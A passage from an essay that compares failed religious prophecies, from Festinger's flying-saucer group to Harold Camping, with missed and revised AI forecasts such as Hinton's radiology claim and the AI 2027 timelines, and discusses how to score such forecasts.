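The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual dignitary, "Brother Henry", and Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not "afford to doubt", a speech that became evidence for the theory. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger recorded that Martin brightened up and started writing the message that cancelled the flood.

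Laughead's speech may still have been sincere, since people sometimes discover what they think when a friend asks. But nobody can know whether he would have said it, or whether Martin would have found her second explanation, if Riecken had not been there. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* estimates that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

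The belief did not last, either. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin went on channelling messages for decades as Sister Thedra. Her later followers filled twenty-four volumes with her teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy or its cancellation. Her original circle scattered within weeks, except for the Laugheads, who stayed in touch with her and remained interested in aliens.

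Festinger also changed his account of how committed the group was. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

Kelly thinks the authors misled their readers on purpose. His best evidence is a sealed box of Martin's papers. In *When Prophecy Fails*, a loyal believer has the box and will not break its seal even to retrieve his own documents. The authors present this as an example of faith surviving. But according to their notes, co-author Riecken had bound the box with a magical "Seal of Protection" and given it to one of the paid observers. The notes also show that the authors left out other facts they had recorded. Those omissions are a serious fault, but researchers who badly want a theory to be true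 can misread their own notes without intending to deceive.

### What the critics of Kelly defend

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to arrive, and Gulyas thinks that deserves more attention. Kelly answers that the psychologists themselves set a stricter standard. When they wrote that events had refuted the Millerites, they expected the Millerites to give up only their belief about the date, not Christianity. By the same rule, Martin's continued interest in aliens does not count as faith in the flood. Martin's remark to the magazine that she never really expected a saucer was hardly a full confession, though, because it rewrote the prediction as well as abandoning it.

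Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, defend the theory against a *New Yorker* article about the controversy. They point out that Festinger and his colleagues never said that belief always grows stronger after a refutation, or that the effect lasts forever. They are right about the five conditions, but the 1956 book also wrongly described Martin and the Laugheads as emerging with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

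Their better argument is that thousands of experiments have tested cognitive dissonance since 1956. In one, from 1975, Christians who accepted an article casting doubt on Jesus's divinity came to believe in his divinity more strongly. But a standard test, in which students write an essay against their own opinions, gave a mixed result when several laboratories together repeated it in 2024. The students shifted towards what they had written, but being free to refuse made no difference, although the theory predicts that it should. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones reply that even the students with supposedly little choice felt fairly free. Either way, an experiment with essays can't establish what a religious movement will do in the months after a prophecy fails.

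Other scholars had doubted the Chicago story long before the archive opened. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, observed that the group had sought press coverage before the flood date, and he recommended discarding the recruiting thesis. Discover also published a sceptical reading that noted how soon the group broke up. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complained instead that scholars had reduced the theory to a single question about recruiting.

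Attempts to find the same pattern elsewhere mostly failed. In a study published in 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden followed a Pentecostal group that expected nuclear war. About 135 people went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. They had made large sacrifices and had one another for company, so the theory ought to have applied. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered that they had. They did not seek converts, even with reporters watching.

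A breakaway Baha'i sect also went underground on 29 April 1980. Its members expected a third of the world's population to die within the first hour, according to *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997). Robert Balch's earlier work found that the failure left the sect smaller and less enthusiastic. Balch and colleagues later found that its leaders kept their faith through further failed predictions while the followers lost theirs. That fits the idea that the people who have committed most find it hardest to give up a belief, but leaders also have a position to protect.

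### Six responses

If recruiting is not the usual response, something else must be. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, started from the work of the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, who had described three reactions. Some groups admit that they got the date wrong, some blame a person or force that interfered, and some insist that the prophecy came true at least in part. The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the field again in 1999. Moreland (2014), in *Harold Camping and May 21, 2011*, draws on both Zygmunt and Dawson. The cases in this literature show six responses:

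- Spiritualising the prediction. The Universal Link, a network of spiritual mediums, expected a visible revelation involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967. A year after nothing happened, one member reported "ample evidence" of a cosmic outpouring of spiritual energies.
- Setting a new date, either a specific one or simply "soon".
- Blaming human error. Members of a flying-saucer group blamed the press for using the word "prophecy", which they thought had lowered humanity's vibrations and repelled the pilots.
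- Calling it a test of faith. Elizabeth Clare Prophet led the Church Universal and Triumphant, whose members built an underground town in Montana to survive a nuclear attack. When none followed on 15 March 1990, she called the episode a "surprise practice run".
- Claiming that action averted the event. After another such disappointment, Prophet credited her followers' prayers and preparations. About a third of the members left.
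- Abandoning the prediction, the group or both.

Groups often use several of these responses in turn. Martin first announced that her followers had averted the flood, Laughead then reinterpreted the promised rescue as a spiritual one, and both later dropped the subject.

Melton thinks spiritualising a failed prophecy is the most common lasting solution, because it replaces a visible event with one that nobody can check. He gives the example of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no child appeared, and she died soon afterwards. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which nobody could disprove. But Turner also predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and when that failed he lost his influence to a rival who set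 no date.

### Miller, the Witnesses and Camping

William Miller expected Christ to return within a year ending in March 1844. When that year passed, his movement eventually settled on 22 October, and an estimated 50,000 people waited. Hiram Edson's congregation in Port Gibson, New York, prayed in his barn past midnight, and some went home at dawn. Edson led the rest in prayer and then set out to comfort his neighbours. On the way, he decided that Miller's movement had the correct date, but that Christ had entered the innermost room of the heavenly sanctuary that day to begin new work there, rather than leaving it for the earth.

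Miller did not follow Edson. "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment," he wrote. Others chose new dates, including one in 1854, and fewer people accepted each one. *When Prophecy Fails* stated that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but Melton replied that it still had several million adherents. Both descriptions are misleading. Edson's idea became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. But the church had only about 3,500 members when it formally organised in 1863, a small fraction of Miller's following, and nearly all of its growth came from people who had never expected Christ's return on 22 October 1844.

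When Adventists marked the 150th anniversary of the disappointment in 1994, they still taught that Jesus would soon return. *The Fragmenting of Apocalypticism within a Denominationalizing Sect* (2019) describes how North American members had come to disagree over that belief.

Jehovah's Witnesses have a longer list of dates. Conway Hall, a London centre for humanist thought, gives 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975, and quotes the slogan their leader Joseph Rutherford coined in 1920, "Millions now living will never die!" Not every date on the list was a forecast, since the founder, Charles Taze Russell, adopted 1874 after it had passed, as the year Christ had returned invisibly. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects more generally to treating the Witnesses' prophecies as forecasts. He argues that they use prophecy mainly to find God's plan in history, and that most of the changes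 came from revising their biblical chronology.

This describes well how the Witnesses see it, but a member who put off having children because of 1975 had treated the date as a forecast. Kelly cites Zygmunt, who found in 1970 that the Witnesses did less recruiting after a failed date, and Richard Singelenberg, who found in 1989 that the 1975 failure had harmed recruiting in the Netherlands. Worldwide, the number of active Witnesses fell slightly in 1977 and 1978. Growth then resumed, though not because of the failure, and there are now about nine million.

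Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, calculated from the Bible that the rapture would come on 21 May 2011. Christin Moreland transcribed his call-in programme on Family Radio to study how he and his listeners coped when it did not. Some callers said that one needed spiritual eyes to see what had happened, and others blamed human error or saw God's purpose in the delay. Camping avoided some questions, stressed how little he knew, and blamed people for having trusted him. Moreland's transcripts are unusually direct evidence, but they leave out listeners who had quietly lost interest, because those people did not ring in.

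*When Prophecies Fail* (Donnis, 2026) recounts that Camping then moved the date to October. October passed too, and in March 2012 he published a letter that called his prediction sinful and said he would not look for another date. Family Radio had listeners and donors but no membership roll, so nobody can say exactly how many believers it lost, but it sold several of its big-city stations over the next two years.

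### Do groups usually survive?

Melton wrote that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". Dawson was more cautious but agreed that many groups survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that both are wrong and that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group.

His main objection is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole class of things by the ones that lasted. A surviving sect has buildings, magazines and members a sociologist can interview, while one that dissolves within a month may leave nothing. In an invented example, 100 groups set a date, 80 collapse and 20 survive. If scholars hear of all the survivors but only one in ten of the collapsed groups, they will have 28 cases to study, 20 of them survivors, and the survival rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%.

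Kelly adds that the known cases don't support the optimistic view even without this correction. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly finds that two of Melton's five groups fell apart immediately and one lost a great many members, and he could not verify what happened to another. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, even though it no longer existed according to his own source.

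These serious errors leave Melton's generalisation with little support. Kelly's has better support, but it isn't a measured rate either, because nobody has a complete list of groups that set dates. The groups may also have failed for other reasons. Kelly himself notes that small UFO clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months, so some groups like Martin's would have dissolved without any prophecy. Whether a group survived also depends on what counts as survival. The Church Universal and Triumphant lost a third of its members, while Miller's movement broke up but left large churches behind.

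Kelly also finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's visions or psychic powers. A Millerite could decide that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust Daniel. Martin's followers had only her word for the flood, so when it didn't come, they had less reason to believe anything else she told them. But Southcott relied on her own visions, yet groups descended from her following lasted for generations, and Camping's use of the Bible did not save his prediction.

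Kelly and Melton disagree less than they seem to. Melton thought that groups survive a failed prophecy because the prediction is only one support for a much larger set of beliefs and friendships. He conceded that a failure would logically be fatal to a group organised around the prediction itself, but thought such groups were rare. Kelly's evidence suggests that they are common and soon forgotten.

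### What can serve as a comparison

Nobody knows how often religious groups survive a failed date, so the fact that people kept warning about AI after one is weak evidence that they resemble a sect. Recruiting harder afterward is no better evidence, because most of the follow-up studies didn't find that sects did this.

A safer test is to compare what could prove the speaker wrong before and after the failure. Miller gave a date that people could check, and it proved wrong. Edson reinterpreted the prophecy as an event in heaven, which nobody on earth could check. The Adventists who chose 1854 made another checkable prediction, which also failed. A new date is therefore not suspicious in itself, and AI forecasters who move theirs may have learned something. It becomes suspicious if the speaker is just as confident each time and never explains why the last date was wrong.

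Claims that action averted a predicted event also differ in the evidence behind them. Programmers who said they had prevented a disaster on 1 January 2000 could show the faulty code and what it would have done, while Martin could offer only another message as evidence.

A fair comparison also has to identify which belief failed. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by the year someone expected, that person was wrong about the timeline, but not necessarily about whether it would be dangerous. Miller's mistake about 1844 likewise did not settle whether Christianity was true. Forecasters deserve credit for admitting their mistakes, but this doesn't distinguish them from prophets, since Miller and Camping both admitted theirs.

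## AI forecasts, their misses and their revisions

A critic who says that AI forecasters are always wrong may mean that machines failed to gain an ability by the predicted year, that an expected catastrophe didn't happen, or that an event happened after a forecaster gave it a low probability. The third kind of miss proves very little by itself, because it should rain on one in ten of the days when an accurate forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain.

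Forecasters often make more than one kind of claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". If superhuman intelligence arrives later than he predicted, only the first claim has failed. Almost all the famous failed forecasts in the history of AI were wrong about when machines would gain a particular ability.

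### Dates that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, supplied the best-known example. In a 1960 essay, which he reprinted in a 1965 book, he said that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, looked up many such predictions in their original context and found this one milder than its reputation. Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. That makes it a more sensible forecast about jobs, but the technical claim was still far too early. Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov.

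The mathematician I. J. Good, one of the first to describe an "intelligence explosion", kept revising his forecast. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to appear before the end of the century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, but Good had already abandoned the 1978 date by 1970.

One of the most extravagant predictions of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. About 27% expected human-level machines within twenty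 years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism was real, that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that many researchers learned from its failure.

Vinge mentioned a complaint that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and responded with a fixed range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty-year forecast in his abstract expired in 2023, which critics can fairly count as a miss, but the range has four years left. He also wrote that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would slow in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

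Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a more recent embarrassment. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10%. Employers can't find enough radiologists, whose average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

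The shortage refutes Hinton's advice about training, but it is weaker evidence about what the machines can do, because American public health insurance pays for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one, and radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested ability directly by giving fifty difficult cases to qualified radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose AI models. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Hinton's prediction was therefore still wrong for hard cases nine years after he made it. The test did not cover routine scans or software built to read them, and AI models have improved since September 2025.

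Hinton responded in two familiar ways, by setting a new date and by admitting error. In 2023 he said that AI would match radiologists in another ten or fifteen years. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

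### Abilities that came sooner than experts expected

Simon and Hinton expected too much too soon, but forecasters have lately made the opposite mistake at least as often. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people predicted events related to AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants included specialists in these subjects and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events in general. The organisers asked 172 questions, and by September 2025 they could score 38 of them.

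Four of the scored questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated its performance. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

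The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

The specialists were less surprised by AI's progress in areas such as mathematics, but that does not show they are right about the risk of extinction from AI. They put that risk much higher than the superforecasters did. In the tournament's original report, their median estimate for this century was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. The organisers compared individual participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The four AI questions also depended largely on the general speed of progress, so the specialists'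 results on them are closer to one success than to four.

Another question in the tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

Prophets usually promise that the kingdom will come within their listeners' lifetimes, and some critics have suspected AI forecasters of doing the same. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive at the last moment it could still benefit them. A forecaster aged forty would expect it in about forty years, and one aged seventy in about ten. If the technology could also prevent death, the law would describe what sceptics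 call the "Rapture of the Nerds".

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and for 55 of these they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only twelve of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that range.

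AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later applied a different test to an updated version of the data. If the law were true, older forecasters would expect much shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The law may still hold for other hopes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reportedly found that people who publicly predicted the copying of minds into computers all expected it around their seventieth birthday, though nobody kept her data. Wishful thinking would be more likely to affect this prediction than predictions of human-level AI, because a copied mind would escape death, while a machine with human intelligence does not in itself save anyone.

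Armstrong and Sotala worked at institutes that took the dangers of AI seriously, so a reader might suspect them of defending their own side. But they also reported a less flattering pattern. About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did predictions that had already failed. A date twenty years away is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work sound relevant but arrives too late to embarrass anyone in mid-career.

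Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. In new figures from Armstrong, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% by other AI researchers, 47% by futurists and 13% by everyone else. The groups did differ, and those who had chosen to build AGI were among the most optimistic about when it would arrive. The error did not affect the lifetime test, which never used that column.

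### What *AI 2027* predicted

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* are near-term, so they can be tested sooner than forecasts set twenty years out. The year in the title is a mode, the single most likely year, while most of the later forecasts are medians, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Partly for this reason, the record is more complicated than many people believe when they say that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues confidently predicted superintelligence for 2027 and then postponed it.

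The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 19% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative probability reaches 51%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the event could happen decades after the most likely year but not decades before it.

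When the scenario was published in April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode and 2028 his median. He explained that Kokotajlo's colleagues had later medians, that changing the year in the story would have been "annoying", and that readers might think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five plausible futures would be slower. But far more people see a title than read a blog post, and Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't add a note about modes and medians to the scenario's introduction until 22 November 2025.

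The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025. By November, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and several newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that some articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later since *AI 2027* was published.

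In 2026 the dates moved earlier again, and the group started reporting other milestones. An "Automated Coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the corresponding milestone for research. In the table, "expert-level AI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Every row except the last gives medians.

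| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
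| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the scenario's events of January 2027 would occur around the end of that year.

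Some predictions were much more accurate than others. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Averaging the grades for each prediction would have given 75% or higher, but the two graders thought the lower figure was the better indicator.

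Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model had actually implied. This correction deserves a second look because it makes their forecast look more accurate, and they gave readers both numbers.

The choice of measures matters more. A critic writing for Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% came mainly from test scores, data centre construction and other indirect signs. The scenario's plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the group itself estimated that this speedup was 17% of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue was relevant, since customers pay for work that gets done, but the reply didn't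 address the research speedup.

The group raised its preliminary grade to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. In November METR published its partly redacted report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, this part of the forecast went from being the weakest to the strongest within a year.

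The result also showed that their model was poor. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive in the group, had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters considered several explanations but couldn't settle on one. They still used a version of the model, keeping only the simulated futures that agreed with METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for a SAR. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend entirely on a model that had just failed, but the methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement supports it less than it appears to.

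### Forecasters and prophets who change the date

Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast in 2025, with 2027 still ahead, whereas Harold Camping moved the rapture from May to October only after the May date had passed. In revising his forecast before its date arrived, Kokotajlo resembles I. J. Good more than he resembles any preacher.

Kokotajlo also gave reasons based on AI itself. In February 2025 he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between AI doing well on tests and doing useful work. Later that year he said that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Having a reason doesn't by itself set him apart from a preacher, who can also revise a date when a rival finds a mistake in the arithmetic, as Miller's followers did when they settled on October. The difference is that other people can measure the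 speed of AI progress without accepting Kokotajlo's other beliefs.

The revisions of 2026 moved the forecast dates earlier. A group whose date has already passed cannot do this, so the difference is partly a matter of circumstances and is little evidence of anyone's character. But the revisions do show that the delays of 2025 were not the start of an endless series of postponements.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. Most concerned METR's measurements of "time horizons", the length of task an AI can finish, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The group had thought the horizon doubled every five and a half months, and new data suggested four or four and a half. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus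 4.6, had impressed him. Of the reasons given, this comes closest to the millenarian habit of reading events as signs. He may have been correcting the requirement in light of new evidence, but he may also just have been excited.

The August revision was small. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, which gave dates similar to those from the old method. The November revision was large, and the group called for an industry-wide pause. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), says that Kokotajlo wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger, whereas believers who expect a kingdom are normally glad to hear that it is closer. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive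 as early as the following year.

Nobody in the group has claimed that the predicted event happened unseen, as Hiram Edson did when he said Miller's prophecy had been fulfilled in heaven, or that the delays were a test of faith. But if 2027 ends without a SAR, the forecasters could say that caution had delayed it, much as Elizabeth Clare Prophet credited her followers' prayers when no missiles came. The forecasts leave room for this excuse because the August ones assume that companies will go "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November one assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

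The assumption is reasonable, since a forecast of what engineers can do will fail if they stop work. But it would become an excuse if the forecasters used it without calculating how much delay it explains. A three-month pause might explain a delay of several months, but it couldn't explain five years. Companies have already reported slowing some of their training, so the group could say now how much later it expects a SAR as a result.

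The size of the changes also gives some reason for doubt. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, although these early figures are rough reconstructions and the last refers to a "point of no return". Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. A forecaster who can guess which way the next revision will go should make it at once. Five moves in a row towards an earlier date suggest that Lifland was reacting too slowly to the evidence, and the two later moves in the other direction suggest that he then became too impatient, or that the evidence was mixed. In either case, a forecast of "2027" from these people might change within months.

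### Can a forecast that keeps changing be wrong?

A trainee radiologist, writing about Hinton in The New Republic in 2024, complained that such predictions "can always be updated, no matter how many times they've been proven demonstrably false". The complaint is serious because we learn nothing from forecasts if forecasters may change a date whenever it becomes awkward and say afterwards that whatever happened was one possibility among many.

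The usual reply is that a forecaster can change a prediction but can't unsay it. Anyone who wrote down the old one can still mark it. The simplest way is to take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it did not, and square the result. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. For the gold medal in mathematics, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns

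(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95,

which is close to the worst possible mark of 1. The specialists' 8.6% earns about 0.84, and someone who had shrugged and said 50% would have earned 0.25. Over many questions, the averages show whether people know what they are talking about. They also show whether the forecasters have good calibration, meaning that the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

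Even a single surprise can be evidence for one model over another. The AI Futures Project's model gave November's acceleration a 4% chance. Events that unlikely happen one time in 25, so the acceleration doesn't prove that the model was wrong. But if another model had given it a 20% chance, our trust in that model relative to the first should now be five times what it was.

The reply works only when the forecast is narrow enough to be proved wrong. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would be possible by April 2030. If there is none by then, and nobody has slowed AI development much, his forecast will have done badly. Lifland gave the same probability for October 2070. His wider range may be more honest, but almost nothing that happens this decade could count heavily against it.

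Kokotajlo has also made predictions old enough to check. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a scenario about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted models that reason step by step, American restrictions on the export of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force, but Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". The record is good but short, and it concerns what AI can do and how people use it. Neither he nor anyone else has a comparable record on whether superintelligence would kill people.

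### What five quiet years would prove

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to score. If one comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and if a year passes safely, the forecaster can say that the risk was real and humanity was lucky. Safe years are still evidence, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

Imagine two views of AI. On the alarmed view there is a 20% chance of catastrophe every year, and on the calm view there is a 1% chance. The probability of five quiet years in a row is

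- on the alarmed view, 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33;
- on the calm view, 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should, after five quiet years, give the alarmed view a probability of

0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26.

After five quiet years, the probability of the alarmed view falls from 50% to about 26%. Those years don't refute it, because they had a one-in-three chance of happening even if it was right. After ten quiet years, the probability would be about 11%. Someone who started out 90% sure of the alarmed view would still be about 76% sure after five, so two sensible people could watch the same uneventful years and still disagree.

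The calculation also shows that a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against more moderate warnings. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year if spread evenly, which is close to the calm view. Five quiet years would hardly count against him, and a critic who mocked him in 2031 would be overlooking that his estimate implied things would probably be fine until then.

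The absence of a catastrophe so far can be evidence, though some people object that anyone alive to look back will necessarily see that humanity has survived. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad answers this objection well. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Survivors can likewise ask which view made their survival more likely. AI catastrophe also includes mass harm and loss of control, which could leave plenty of people alive to notice.

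A stronger objection is that the danger may not be the same every year. Hardly anyone thinks that a chatbot from 2022 could have taken over the world. In the usual argument the risk comes from systems more capable than their makers, so it would be tiny at first and would grow as AI improved. Suppose that the alarmed view gives risks of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10% in five successive years. The chance of getting through all five is then

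0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86.

The calm view gives five years without a catastrophe a probability of 0.95, and the alarmed view gives them a somewhat lower one. Five such years are therefore weak evidence about later danger. They lower the probability that the alarmed view is right only from 50% to about 47%, even though that view might put the danger at 20% or more in the sixth year.

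The same reasoning would excuse a forecaster indefinitely. If the dangerous machine is always the next one, no number of quiet years can count against the warning, which becomes as hard to check as Edson's sanctuary in heaven. To avoid this, the forecaster has to say beforehand at what level of ability the danger becomes serious and how large it would then be. Lifland and colleagues have done the first of these. They think that companies are not on track to give a SAR the intended goals, and that using a badly aligned one to design its successors would put humanity in "an extremely bad position". If a company builds one in 2027, uses it in that way and nothing terrible happens by 2032, those five years will be much stronger evidence against the warning than the last five have been.

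## Does the resemblance give a reason to disbelieve the warnings?

Events take years to count for or against a forecast, and many critics think they can judge the warnings of AI catastrophe already. They argue that the warnings sound like earlier prophecies of the end, all of which were wrong. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. Warnings of AI catastrophe resemble millenarian beliefs.
2. Millenarian beliefs have always been false.
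3. Beliefs that come out of this pattern of thinking are unreliable.
4. So warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little credence.

### Who makes the argument

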